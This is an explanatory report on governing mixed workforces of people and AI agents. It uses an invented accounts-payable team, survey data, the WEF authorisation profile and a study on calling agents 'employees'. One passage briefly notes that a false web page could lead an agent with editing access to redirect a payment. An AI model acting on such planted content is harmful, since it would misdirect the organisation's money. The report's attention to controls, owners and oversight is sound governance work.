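# How organisations govern people and AI agents who work together

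## What a mixed workforce is and where its governance breaks

A mixed workforce is the people and AI agents who share an organisation's work. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses its own steps towards a goal and acts through tools such as email, databases or payment systems. Most organisations have one set of rules for staff and another for software. Agents do work that staff also do, but the organisation owns and runs them as software, so each set of rules covers only part of what they do.

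### What makes software an agent

Most people first used this kind of AI as a chatbot, which answers a typed question and leaves any further action to the person. An agent works in a loop. The model receives a goal and some information, then picks an action, such as a database search. The surrounding software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which picks the next one, until the agent reaches the goal or a limit. An agent may therefore send a foolish email to a supplier before anyone has read it, whereas a chatbot would only produce a draft.

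People often confuse agents with older automation because both act without a person. A script for invoices might compare the price and quantity on an invoice with those on the purchase order, approve the invoice if they match and reject it if they don't. The script's programmer fixed every step in advance. Given an invoice that doesn't match, an agent might find an email in which the buyer accepted a new price, look up the delivery note, and then write to the supplier about two missing boxes, without anyone having specified that sequence. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a guide for companies produced with the consultancy Capgemini, makes the same distinction. An agent may suit a job if people can state the goal and the limits but not the steps. If they can fix every step, the result is automation, however complicated it looks.

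Autonomy is how far an agent chooses its own steps without direction from a person. Authority is what it is permitted to do. An agent with a login to the company's bank account is able to send money, but someone has to decide whether it may. According to the World Economic Forum, organisations can increasingly describe what an agent is capable of, but often lack a consistent way to settle what it may do in a particular workflow. This finding comes from workshops and interviews, so it reflects practitioners' experience and doesn't measure how many organisations have the problem.

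An agent holds a role in a team when it has an ongoing part of the work that colleagues rely on it to do. It handles the cases it receives and passes some on. A role also carries decision rights, meaning the recognised power to make, approve or stop a given kind of decision. Being on the organisation chart, which surveys now ask managers about, does not settle what those rights are.

The forum compares taking on an agent to taking on a new employee, because in both cases the organisation assesses abilities, assigns duties, grants access and arranges supervision. But it says that an agent, unlike an employee, has no clear legal status, no moral responsibility and no reputation to protect, so a warning letter would change nothing. Each agent therefore needs an accountable owner, the named person who answers for its work.

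Managers still find it natural to compare AI agents to colleagues. Ransbotham, Kiron and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,102 people in 116 countries in spring 2025 for *The Emerging Agentic Enterprise*, and 76% saw agentic AI as more like a coworker than a tool. Far fewer (10%) agreed that AI systems held decision-making authority, though 35% expected them to within three years.

### An invented accounts-payable team

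The example here is an invented accounts-payable team, which checks and pays a company's bills from suppliers. Its figures are illustrative. The team has 12 staff and three agents, and receives 10,000 invoices a month. One agent matches invoices to purchase orders, one queries suppliers when something is missing or does not add up, and one prepares payments. The agents finish 8,000 of the invoices alone and pass the other 2,000 to people. Passing a case from an agent to a person, or from one person to another, is usually called escalation.

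Spread evenly, the 2,000 invoices come to about 167 a month for each member of staff, or roughly eight per working day. This is more work than it sounds, because the agents have already taken the easy invoices and left those that are disputed, unusual or possibly fraudulent. If the agents get one in a hundred of the other 8,000 wrong, 80 bad invoices a month go through without any member of staff seeing them.

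The company might not need agents for all of this. Many of the 8,000 presumably match their orders exactly, and a script could clear those more cheaply and predictably. The World Economic Forum advises organisations to check, before they start, whether a task needs agents.

Finance departments commonly split duties between people so that a second person can catch the first one's mistake or fraud. Splitting duties between the team's three agents can give less protection if they all run on the same underlying model, because a single weakness in that model can affect all three at once. The forum raises this danger for any organisation with many agents.

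### How many organisations use agents

The answer depends on who is surveyed and whether trials are counted. *The state of AI in 2026*, a global survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), separates trials from "scaling", the phase after experiments and pilots and the closest measure of regular use in these surveys. It collected answers from 1,719 people in 97 countries between 4 May and 8 June 2026. KPMG (2026), the accounting and consulting firm, gives a third-quarter figure for the United States that combines trials and use. Its panel is narrow. At the end of 2025, KPMG polled 130 US business leaders, all at organisations with annual revenue of $1 billion or more. The British government's *AI Adoption Research* (2026) includes even the smallest businesses.

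| Survey | Who answered | Regular use of agents | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinkoff and colleagues | 595 people at organisations with revenue of $1 billion or more | 40% | 33% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,035 people at smaller organisations | 22% | 37% |
| KPMG | Leaders of large US organisations | 62%, trials included | Not separate |
| *AI Adoption Research* | UK businesses of all sizes | About 1% | Not separate |

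The results of the first two surveys are closer than they look. Adding trials to regular use gives 73% for McKinsey's large organisations, against KPMG's 62%. Growth has come mostly from large organisations, where regular use rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while it hardly changed in smaller ones. Regular use can also be limited, since it means use in at least one business function. Even in IT, the function respondents named most often, only about 12% reported it.

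In Britain, 16% of businesses use any AI and 7% of those use agents, which gives the figure of about 1%. Much of the gap between 1% and 40% comes from company size, since most businesses are tiny. Survey results also depend on who answers. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) points out that surveys of senior executives find some AI in 71% of UK firms, while its own June 2026 survey found it in 35% of firms with ten or more staff.

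US official statistics provide a check on McKinsey's figures, although they don't count agents separately. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of US firms using AI of any kind at about 18% in April 2026, based on a Census Bureau survey with some 117,000 responses and a response rate of around 10%. McKinsey's figure for smaller organisations is higher, at 22%, even though it counts only those that have taken agents past the trial stage. Some of these organisations have revenues of hundreds of millions of dollars, which may explain part of the gap, but people with an interest in AI are probably also more likely to answer McKinsey's survey. Together, the surveys suggest that a large minority of very big companies now use agents regularly somewhere in the business, and that an ordinary small business probably does not.

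### The two usual sets of rules

Personnel management begins before a person arrives, when the organisation describes a job, interviews candidates, checks references and signs a contract. A manager then assigns work, answers questions, notices when something seems wrong, and periodically compares the person's work with what the job requires. If the work falls short, the manager usually starts with a conversation, then gives a written warning, and the organisation may eventually dismiss the person. Departure involves notice, a handover and a last day when someone closes the person's accounts and collects their laptop. This process depends on the person being able to explain their decisions and having something to lose.

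Software management starts when a department makes a business case for buying a program, security staff examine it and finance approves the cost. An administrator then sets which data the program can read and which actions it can take. Under change control, anyone who later wants to alter the program must describe the change, test it, get approval and keep a way to reverse it. When the program is retired, the IT department saves any data the company needs, ends the licence and switches the program off. These steps work well for a program that keeps behaving as it did in testing.

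Controls designed for software or for employees are a poor fit for an agent. It can respond differently to two similar emails even when nobody has changed its code, and it has no career for an appraisal to affect. Ransbotham and colleagues describe the competing demands this creates inside companies. IT leaders want predictable systems with clear specifications, finance chiefs want measurable returns and a depreciation schedule, and personnel managers want a way to supervise and assess the same agent's performance.

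An agent is still software, and stricter software rules would probably be enough for the matching agent if it only reads documents and reports a result. The supplier agent is harder to govern this way, because access rules determine which mailbox it can use but not what it may promise in an email. The World Economic Forum therefore counts as authority not only permission to read or write data, but also acting as the organisation's representative and making commitments that bind it. Companies have long handled these last two powers through job descriptions and signing limits, which they wrote for people.

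### Three ways the rules fail

Suppose that the analyst who set up the supplier agent takes a job elsewhere. The personnel department works through its list for leavers: final pay, the laptop, a new manager for anyone who reported to her. The agent is not an employee, so it is not on the list. IT closes her accounts, but the agent has its own account, which works perfectly well and gives nobody a reason to look at it. Three weeks later the agent agrees to pay a supplier early, and the finance director asks who allowed that. Both departments followed their procedures. (Had the agent run under the analyst's own login, it would have stopped on her last day, and suppliers' questions would have piled up without anyone knowing why.)

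The World Economic Forum says every agent needs a named owner for defining its role, granting its authority, accepting the risk, supervising actions with serious consequences and approving significant changes. The analyst may have done all of this, some of it without keeping a record. An agent register, which lists the organisation's agents and their owners, would at least show that the agent has no owner.

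It would not help with unregistered agents. Staff can now build agents with simple tools, and the forum expects some of these agents to spread between teams because they are useful. The ONS found that 55% of employed people in Great Britain use AI for work or education, compared with the 35% of businesses that report using it. The two measures differ, and some of the gap comes from people using AI to study, but the figures are consistent with employers being unaware of some of their staff's AI use.

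Now suppose the company sends all 2,000 escalated invoices to one manager, who must approve each before payment. This is a checkpoint, where an agent must stop until a person approves. The manager can spare an hour a day. Over 20 working days, that means 100 invoices a day, or 36 seconds for each. A proper check means opening the invoice, the order, the delivery note and the agent's correspondence with the supplier, which might take five minutes. One day's invoices would then need more than eight hours. (These figures are illustrative too.) Like most people in that position, the manager clicks "approve" without a proper check.

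Neither set of rules catches this, because the software log shows that a person approved every payment and the manager's appraisal shows no backlog. Margery Connor, Chevron's chief data and analytics officer, told Ransbotham and colleagues that her company always has a person review the output to determine "whether it makes sense or not". This rule is sensible, but its value depends on how much time the reviewer has. The people who set the rule may also find it hard to notice the strain. In the survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, 47% of middle managers and individual staff reported at least one ill effect from using AI at work, such as feeling overwhelmed by the volume of its output, compared with 31% of executives and senior managers.

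The third failure comes from how agents are funded. Suppose the matching agent began as a project with one year of funding. When the year ends, the project team moves on and the money for people to check and correct the agent runs out, but the agent keeps matching invoices. Salaries have to be budgeted and software licences renewed, so someone regularly has to decide whether to keep paying for them. An agent often costs a little each time it runs, and those charges can go unnoticed in a general IT bill, so it can keep running without anyone making that decision.

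Companies appear to have approval processes for AI spending but limited information about what they are spending. KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026) found that 61% of the organisations it surveyed had approval processes and 66% had monitoring dashboards, but only 26% could see in full and in real time what their AI systems cost to run. Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey* (2026) found that most organisations would need several business days or longer to pause AI use that had exceeded its approved cost. In five working days, the invented team would process another 2,500 invoices.

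Many companies do cut back their agents when running costs start to exceed the value produced. In a separate KPMG survey of 2,145 senior leaders worldwide, reported by the trade news site PPC Land (2026), nearly half said their organisations had narrowed, delayed or paused agents for this reason. But pausing agents leaves people with more work. If the accounts-payable team switches off its agents, the 10,000 invoices still arrive each month, and the 12 people who had been handling 2,000 of them must handle them all.

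## Choosing what people and agents should have in common

In the invented accounts-payable team, the supplier agent lost its owner, a manager had 36 seconds to approve each invoice, and the matching agent kept running after its funding ended. Neither the personnel rules nor the software rules covered these problems. A company can respond by managing its agents much as it manages staff, or by extending its software rules to cover everything an agent does. It can also build a joint framework, with shared functions where people and agents have the same needs, such as spending limits, and separate ones elsewhere.

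Reasonable arguments support each design, but there is little evidence for choosing between them. The most relevant evidence is an experiment on what managers do when they are told that an AI agent is an employee. It supports a narrower conclusion than most of the press coverage suggests.

### Managing agents like staff

Noam Koriat, the director of information systems audit at Discount Bank, proposes managing AI agents much as organisations manage staff. The proposal appears on the blog of ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and manage computer systems, but it is Koriat's own and not an ISACA standard. Koriat calls agents "AI resources", by analogy with human resources, and applies three areas of personnel practice to them: workforce turnover, appraisal and reward, and employee relations. An organisation would decide how to count and assign its agents, how to appraise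 them, what to do when one breaches its limits, and which steps it must take to retire one. A single function would then govern people and agents together and plan their combined capacity.

Planning staff holidays and agent downtime together would help the accounts-payable team. Suppose IT wants to take the supplier agent out of service for two weeks in December, when half the staff have booked holidays. If separate departments handle the two requests, they could easily approve both without noticing the overlap.

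Google's *Unified Management System for a Hybrid Workforce of Human and Computational Agents* (2026) describes software that would send each task either to people or to agents and keep one set of records for both. Under its principle of "structural symmetry", agents have digital identities and go through a life cycle parallel to that of staff, with onboarding, performance evaluation and a structured departure. Google lists the document as a patent, but on 24 March 2026 the same abstract appeared on Technical Disclosure Commons, which companies generally use to publish ideas so that nobody else can patent them. The document proposes a design, so it does not show that such a system works.

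Joseph Fuller of Harvard makes the best case for the personnel approach. In *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents* (2026), he argues that companies are missing out on AI's value because they have not reorganised work around it. If managers have to give an agent a defined role, clear limits and regular evaluations, they also have to decide which work belongs to people. Fuller expects staff to accept an agent more readily when it solves a specific annoyance. In accounts payable, "the agent that chases missing delivery notes" is easier to understand and judge than "our new AI platform". Fuller applies these management practices to agents without holding the agents accountable, and keeps people responsible for oversight and risk.

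Some parts of the personnel cycle suit agents poorly. Rewards mean nothing to an agent, and headcount is a poor measure of its capacity. If the company runs ten copies of the matching agent at the end of the month and one the rest of the time, it would be odd to record the drop as nine departures.

### Governing agents as software

Matthew Kropp, a managing director at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), takes a much less personal view of agents. In Rogelberg (2026), *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, he says that AI is "just a piece of software" that nobody can hire or fire, so a person has to be responsible for the process. Kropp wasn't proposing to leave agents to the IT department, but he identifies the main attraction of a software-only design, which is that it gives staff no artificial colleague to blame.

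Software controls can also be stricter than anything an employer can impose on a person. A clerk with a $5,000 approval limit might still approve $50,000 and have to explain it afterwards, whereas a payment system can reject every request above $5,000 that comes from an agent. (These limits are illustrative.)

The need to test agents is another reason to favour software methods. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that language models are unreliable in different ways from people. Models invent answers and lose track of long tasks, and their abilities are uneven. A manager who sees an employee reconcile a difficult account can usually assume that the employee could reconcile an easy one. That assumption is unsafe with an agent, so the company would learn more from testing it on several hundred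 invoices than from an annual appraisal. Reid and colleagues use words such as "planning" and "negotiating" to describe agents, but they add that these words imply no human-like understanding, intent or moral agency.

This design is weak because much of what an agent does is a business matter. Whether the supplier agent may offer to pay early, for example, depends on the company's cash and on how much it needs that supplier. IT staff can enforce the decision, but somebody in finance must make it. Somebody must also find staff time for the cases the agent passes on. A company that adds a business owner, limits on commitments and a budget for staff time to its software rules has more or less built a joint framework.

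### Sharing some functions and separating others

In a November 2025 report from MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG, Ransbotham and colleagues argue that an agent is both a tool and a coworker. The company owns it, as it owns a machine, but has to supervise it because its output can be unpredictable. The agent loses value as its model falls behind or becomes less accurate, and may gain value as staff train it further on the company's own work. No single department is equipped to handle all of this, so Ransbotham and colleagues want IT, personnel, finance and operations to work within one framework.

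They also expect the amount of supervision to vary within a company. Chandra Kapireddy, formerly head of generative AI at Truist Bank, described using some systems with a person in the process and others without one, depending on the risk. Ransbotham and colleagues recommend that IT, personnel and business units meet regularly to renegotiate what agents may do. In the invented team, the matching agent might clear exact matches on its own, while the supplier agent waits for approval before changing payment terms. Among survey respondents whose organisations used agents extensively, 58% expected governance structures to change within three years, compared with 37% of those whose organisations had no plans to use agents.

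This account is the best argument for a joint framework, although parts of it lean towards the personnel design. It recommends an "HR for agents" function to recruit, onboard, evaluate, retrain and retire agents. Vibhor Rastogi of Citi Ventures told the researchers that agents need training, coaching and supervision, as coworkers do. Much of this is ordinary testing and maintenance described in personnel terms, and it does no obvious harm.

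A company can leave open whether an agent is more like a tool or a coworker, but it has to be clear about who answers for a duplicate payment of $40,000. So Ransbotham and colleagues go too far when they praise companies that accept "permanent ambiguity" over whether a person or an agent answers for a decision. They also report that 95% of respondents at the companies that use agents most said AI had improved their job satisfaction, and take this as a sign that companies do better to embrace the confusion than to classify AI narrowly. Those respondents may just have been glad to lose some tedious work. The report draws on an opinion survey and 11 interviews with executives, and it doesn't compare companies that govern agents in different ways.

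### What happened when managers heard "AI employee"

In May 2026, six months after that report, another group of BCG researchers gave seemingly opposite advice. In the Harvard Business Review article *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026) warned that calling agents employees makes people check the agents' work less well. The article is based on *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a study by Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026). Emma Wiles is a business professor at Boston University, and her co-authors work at BCG's research institute.

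The researchers first surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in personnel and finance, most of them in the United States. About 31% said that their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said that their company listed AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts. Of these companies, 31% had more than 10,000 employees, compared with 17% of the rest.

About a week later, the managers received five documents containing deliberate errors and had 20 minutes to review as many as they could. Finance managers checked budgets and personnel managers checked job descriptions. The documents were identical for everyone in the same field, but the researchers gave three accounts of who had drafted them. One group read that they had used an AI tool to produce the drafts. Another read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them and appeared on the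 department's chart. The third group read the same about a human employee called Alex. After dropouts and an attention check, 813 managers remained, split fairly evenly between the groups.

Wiles and colleagues scored each review in two ways. Recall is the share of the errors that a manager caught. Precision is the share of the manager's flags that pointed to real errors, so it falls when someone flags things that are correct. Their main measure, the F1 score, combines the two:

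F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The score runs from 0 to 1, and a manager needs both good recall and good precision to do well. The researchers also asked each manager whether they wanted another person to review the documents, and how they would divide responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system and the organisation's leaders.

The table compares the AI-employee group with the AI-tool group. "Chart companies" are those that already had agents on their charts.

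| Outcome | Tool group, all managers | Change with "AI employee" | Tool group, chart companies | Change with "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.48 | Almost none | 0.44 | Down 0.07 |
| Errors caught | 41% | Almost none | 37% | Down 7 points |
| Asked for another review when this carried a risk | 46% | Up 3 points | 50% | Up 22 points |
| Responsibility placed on self | 59% | Down 2 points | 51% | Down 9 points |
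| Responsibility placed on the AI | 14% | Up 3 points | 19% | Up 8 points |

Across the full sample, none of the differences was statistically significant at the 5% level. The results that made headlines come only from the chart companies. For those companies, the F1 score fell by 0.069 from 0.44 (about 16%), and requests for another review rose by 22 percentage points from 50% (a relative increase of about 44%).

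The Harvard Business Review article has a different number. According to BCG's summary of it, managers "identified 18% fewer errors" when they were told that AI was an employee. The summary omits the restriction to chart companies, and O'Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your "coworkers"*, repeated the 18% as a finding about people in general. The March 2026 draft of the study does not contain the 18% figure. The closest result there is a drop in recall of 7.1 points from 37%, or about 19%. The article probably used recall with slightly different data, since "fewer errors" describes recall better than it describes an F1 score. HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* covers a July 2026 version of the paper, which has a new subtitle and the same 16%.

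### How much weight the result can bear

The 16% figure comes from a small group. The draft does not give its size, but 23% of 813 is about 187 managers, or roughly 60 for each account of who wrote the documents. Wiles and colleagues estimate that the employee label changed the F1 score by 0.084 more at chart companies than elsewhere. The standard error is 0.039, which gives a 95% range of about 0.01 to 0.16, so the true difference could be tiny or nearly twice the estimate. The evidence for the rise in requests for review is stronger, with a range of about 8 to 42 points. The evidence for the shift in responsibility is weaker and would fail the usual 5% test.

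Managers were also not assigned to chart companies at random. Wiles and colleagues checked whether heavy AI use, company size or working in the technology industry produced the same pattern, and none did. Chance often produces an apparent effect in one subgroup of a study that found none overall. The researchers registered the experiment and its outcomes in advance, but the draft doesn't make clear whether they had also planned to split the managers this way.

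Managers at companies with agents on a chart were more likely than others to say that their organisation presented AI as a teammate (51% against 24%). Oddly, they were also more likely to say that it presented AI as a tool (76% against 56%) and that it discouraged AI use (18% against 9%). Large companies may well send mixed messages. Some respondents may also tend to say yes whatever the question, in which case the true share with agents on a chart is below the reported 23%.

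The descriptions of the author also differed in more than the label. Managers had "recently started using" the AI tool, whereas ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months, so managers may have relaxed because ALEX-3 seemed to have a track record. But the human Alex had also been there for six months, and managers at chart companies reviewed Alex's drafts at least as well as the tool's. Familiarity alone therefore doesn't explain the drop.

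The 44% also needs careful interpretation. When asking for another review carried no reward or penalty, 98% of managers in the comparison group wanted one, so the researchers added both. Managers who asked for a review gained three prize tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and lost three if they had caught more. Average recall at the chart companies was 37% or less, so asking was often the right choice. By the study's measure, managers there who had read about ALEX-3 were better at asking for help when they needed it. Kropp told Rogelberg that the extra requests were "passing the buck", which seems a little harsh, although a colleague does have to do the extra work.

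Despite these doubts, the result is a good enough reason to avoid the label. The proposed mechanism is plausible. Wiles told HRD that people who find a mistake in a spreadsheet tend to blame themselves, but if they started calling the spreadsheet Steve, they might eventually decide that Steve had made it. Krass recounts in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that staff at one company in the study already ask why "Kevin", their AI agent, made a mistake.

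The benefits of the label also look small. In the experiment, it did not make managers want to use AI more, so the result doesn't support Fuller's hope that treating agents like employees improves adoption. About 90% of the tool group already wanted to use AI, however, which left little room for an increase. The label also didn't change how much decision-making authority managers would give the AI. The March draft found no effect on job worries in the experiment, although Rogelberg reports that the label made managers more worried about their jobs and less trusting. Both feelings appear in the survey among managers whose leaders call AI a teammate, but a survey can't show whether the language caused them.

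### What the experiment leaves open

Wiles and colleagues changed what managers believed about the author of some documents. They did not test whether personnel and IT should keep a common list of agents, whether agents and clerks should have the same spending limits, or whose budget should pay for checking. The result is therefore evidence against employee labels but gives very little reason to reject joint governance. A joint framework could easily include their own recommendations, which are to give each agent an accountable human owner, set minimum standards for reviewing important decisions, and make sure that requests for another review don't replace careful checking.

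The draft describes a hypothetical example similar to the invented team, in which an accounts-payable agent called Heath Ledger has a job title and monthly performance reviews. It matches invoices to purchase orders, asks for missing documents and schedules routine payments, but cannot release money until a manager approves. The company could drop the name and job title, and call the monthly review a test, without losing any of these controls.

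However, the label had a clear effect only at companies that had already put agents on their organisation charts, so official recognition may make the label believable. Even managers who read about a tool took less responsibility at these companies (51%, against 62% elsewhere), though other differences between the companies may explain that gap. A joint framework also gives agents official recognition, and a register that looked like a staff directory might lead managers to take less responsibility. Kropp told Rogelberg that companies can put AI on charts and give it a name as long as they actively manage the effect on staff. It seems simpler to list each agent by its function, under the name of the person responsible for it.

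### Lattice and Moderna

By Rogelberg's account, Lattice, a company that sells personnel software, announced in the summer of 2024 that it would onboard, train and manage AI "employees" like human workers. People reacted badly, particularly because Lattice had laid off 15% of its human staff, and the company withdrew some of the "rights" it had planned for the agents. Lattice could have set up and tested its agents without offering them any rights. According to Krass, a manager in the study by Wiles and colleagues told the researchers that putting AI on the organisation chart is a good way to make people feel replaceable.

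Moderna, the vaccine maker, instead combined its personnel and IT departments into one, called People and Digital Technology, under its personnel chief, Tracey Franklin. The aim was to be better able to "architect the flow of work", according to UNLEASH's *Why Moderna merged HR and IT* (2025). Ransbotham and colleagues go beyond that aim and present the merger as a sign that companies must manage agents as part of the workforce.

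The joint post appears to have lasted. Moderna's *Leadership* page, which includes workforce figures for 2025, lists Franklin as Chief People and Digital Technology Officer, and her company biography says she leads both the talent and digital organisations. Moderna has announced several changes to its operating model, according to RTTNews, but it is unclear whether they affect the department.

A shared boss can settle arguments between personnel and IT about who should pay for an agent or supervise it, which is useful in a company with thousands of employees. But merging the departments doesn't by itself give any agent an owner, and most organisations could fix the worst gap more cheaply. When the analyst who set up the supplier agent resigned, it would have been enough for the personnel department's leavers' checklist to ask which agents she was responsible for.

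### Which functions to share

A function is worth sharing if a decision about staff affects agents, or the other way round. Authority is the clearest case. Suppose clerks in the invented team may not agree to new payment terms above $5,000, but nobody has set such a limit for the supplier agent. Neither department will notice unless someone compares the rules for clerks with those for agents. A shared list of decision rights would show the difference, and the limits in each agent's authorisation record could come from that list.

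Budgets affect each other in the same way. IT could save money by moving the matching agent to a cheaper model. If the agent then passed on 2,500 invoices a month instead of 2,000, and each took five minutes to check, the finance team would need about 42 more hours of staff time. Separate budgets would record a saving in IT and an unexplained backlog in finance. (All of these figures are illustrative.)

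Only some records should cover both people and agents. Anyone investigating a wrong payment should be able to see, in one place, what each person and agent did to the invoice. But the company has no reason to put agents in its personnel files, and it shouldn't start recording every click by staff just because it records every action by an agent.

Employment status, sanctions and rights should stay separate for people and agents because they depend on a person having interests and legal standing that the employer must respect. An employee accused of approving a false invoice should have a chance to explain, whereas the company can cut off an agent's access first and investigate afterwards. If the agent's owner ignored repeated warnings about it, any disciplinary action applies to the owner under the ordinary personnel rules.

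| Function | Share or separate | For staff | For agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Share | A manager answers for the team's work, and employees also answer for their own | A named person answers for all of the agent's work |
| Authority | Share | One list of decision rights and spending limits | The same list, with software enforcing the limits where it can |
| Budget | Share | Salaries, including time spent checking agents | Running costs, tests and changes, in the same plan as staff time |
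| Records of work | Share | The case file shows each decision | The same file shows each action |
| Standard of work | Share | A target for wrong payments | The same target or a stricter one |
| Method of review | Separate | Appraisal and conversation | Tests and samples of completed work |
| Employment status | Separate | A contract of employment | None, because the company owns or licenses the software |
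| Sanctions | Separate | Warnings or dismissal, after a fair process | No punishment, only correction, reduced access or shutdown |
| Rights | Separate | Pay, leave, privacy and a hearing | No employment rights, only permissions that the company can withdraw at once |
| Place on charts | Separate | Name and job title | Function, listed under the owner's name |

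## Registering agents and naming who answers for them

When the supplier agent in the invented accounts-payable team agreed to pay a supplier early, the finance director could not find out who had allowed it. The usual remedy is an agent register. To build one, a company has to find its agents, give each one its own log-in, name its owner and deputy, and record its purpose. The company then has the harder task of keeping the register accurate as people change jobs and software changes.

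### Finding the agents

The IT department's records will show only the agents that IT bought or built. To find the rest, the company can have finance check who pays for AI services, including small monthly charges on expense claims. The administrators of agent-building tools can list what staff have made with them, and security staff can look for accounts that handle hundreds of cases an hour. The company should also ask staff directly and promise that nobody will get into trouble for answering, because staff who expect a telling-off will keep quiet about an agent that saves them two hours a day.

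The World Economic Forum says a staff-built agent needs formal authorisation once it connects to the organisation's systems, works across teams or takes actions with serious consequences. Simpler experiments need less paperwork. If a clerk builds an agent that searches the web for suppliers' new addresses and gives her a list, one line in the register is enough. The agent would need a full authorisation record before she let it edit supplier records, which also hold bank details, because a false web page could lead it to redirect a payment.

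BNY, a large New York bank, limits how widely staff can share the AI agents they build. According to OpenAI, staff could at first build agents on the bank's AI platform only for their own use. Certain teams and roles can now share theirs with up to ten colleagues. A limit like this gives a company a natural point to register an agent, before many people depend on it.

### Giving each agent its own identity

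If the payment agent uses a clerk's account, the log shows the clerk preparing every payment, and the agent can do anything the clerk can do. The company also can't cut off the agent without locking out the clerk. Sharing a log-in is still tempting because it needs no setup.

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends that one central system issue and track a unique identity for each agent. The records should also show in what capacity the agent acted. If the supplier agent emails a supplier, for example, the log should show whether it was following its normal routine or a particular clerk's request. As a rule of thumb, people should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

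This is more complicated when one agent calls on another. Under the World Economic Forum's rule, the agent called on may do only what both have permission to do. The matching agent, which can't make payments itself, therefore can't have the payment agent make one for it. Taken literally, the rule would also stop the matching agent from handing over an approved invoice for payment. The company could avoid this by having the accounting system start the payment agent, or by authorising the agents as one system, which the forum recommends when agents work together.

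Software makers now offer products that keep people and agents in the same records. IMDA cites Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, which extends the directory that many companies already use for staff log-ins. It gives each agent an identity and lets the company name a technical owner and a separate sponsor, who answers for the agent's business purpose. Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* (2026) describes Workday as a platform for managing people, money and AI agents. Workday sells a register called the Agent System of Record. These products can store an owner's name, but that doesn't show that the owner has checked the agent recently.

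### Choosing an owner and replacing one

The right owner may not be obvious when an agent does several kinds of work. Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, describes an agent that responds to an employee's question about parental leave by explaining the policy, calculating the employee's entitlement, suggesting a plan and filing the request. James Cook of IBM told Aquino that if the agent gets something wrong, the company needs to know whether personnel, IT, compliance or the manager of the process owns it.

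The accounts-payable manager is probably the best person to answer for the supplier agent, because she decides what the team may promise suppliers. IT staff would still maintain the agent's technical controls. The World Economic Forum separates the owner, who answers for the agent's results, from a risk owner, who approves its authority. This separation is sensible because the manager who wants an agent to do more should not be the only person deciding whether to allow it. The forum also advises companies to decide in advance what happens if the person running the agent and the risk owner disagree.

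An owner needs the power to stop the agent and enough time to supervise it. A deputy needs the same power, because agents keep working while their owners are on holiday.

An agent should get a new owner when its current owner leaves or moves to another job. Moves are easier to miss because the person's account stays open and colleagues can still ask them about the agent. The checklist for internal moves should therefore include the same question about agents as the leavers' checklist. The outgoing owner lists any open problems, and the new owner reads the authorisation record and accepts the role in writing. IT then redirects the agent's alerts and replaces any passwords or keys the outgoing owner knew. If nobody has accepted by the owner's last day, the deputy could take over for 30 days. The agent stops after that if there is still no new owner, which gives managers a reason to find one.

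### The World Economic Forum's authorisation record

In May 2026 the forum published the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP), a template for the authorisation record. Each profile covers one agent, or one group of agents working together, in one workflow. If the company also used its payment agent for staff expenses, the agent would need a second profile.

The profile has seven sections, lettered A to G. Here is a short version for the invented team's payment-preparing agent, with illustrative entries.

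| Section | What it records | Entry for the payment-preparing agent |
|---|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | The agent's job, its limits and its owner | Drafts payments for approved invoices. Owner: accounts-payable manager. Deputy: payments supervisor |
| B. Operating context | Workflow, users, systems, data and countries | Reads approved invoices and supplier bank details, and writes drafts in the bank's portal. Domestic suppliers only |
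| C. Authority and consequential events | What the agent may do, what needs approval and what is forbidden | May draft payments. A person must approve each release of money. May never change bank details |
| D. Controls and enforcement | How the systems enforce those limits | Own log-in, with no power to release money or edit supplier records. IT has tested the stop switch |
| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | Test results needed before launch, and before any increase in authority | 500 past invoices, 20 of them with altered bank details. No forbidden action in any test |
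| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | What the agent has done, what went wrong and what changed | Model version and settings at launch. One duplicate draft in week three, which a clerk caught |
| G. Sign-offs and re-authorisation | Who approved the agent and when they must look again | Manager and finance director. Review in six months, or on any change of model, access or owner |

The team would complete sections A to C and plan D and E before building anything. Before launch, it would put the controls in place, run the tests, start the log and collect the signatures. Once the agent is running, the team would keep F up to date and revisit the other sections when something changes.

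The forum sets a completion test for each section. Section C is incomplete until every action with serious consequences has a checkpoint and an approver. For section D, engineers must show that they can pause the agent and revoke its access, and that nobody can bypass the controls in normal operation. Without that test, the company has no evidence that the agent will behave as the first three sections describe.

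A long profile takes time to write, so a manager who has to complete one for the clerk's address finder may decide not to report the tool. The forum lets organisations match the amount of detail to the risk, and calls the profile an early contribution towards a standard. It also suggests basing a register on the profiles. For the payment agent, the company could copy the owner, access, model version and review date from the profile into the register.

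### Dividing responsibility inside the firm and with suppliers

IMDA gives more detail than the forum on working with outside suppliers. Singapore launched its framework in January 2026. In the announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry (MDDI) stressed that people remain ultimately accountable for agents. Version 1.5 of the framework, published in May, added company case studies and a more detailed breakdown of the outside firms that may be involved.

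IMDA divides the work inside a firm among four groups. Senior leaders decide what agents may be used for and set the rules for managing risk. Product teams design, test and monitor the agents, and teach people to use them. Cybersecurity staff set minimum protections and look for weaknesses. Users follow the rules and report problems.

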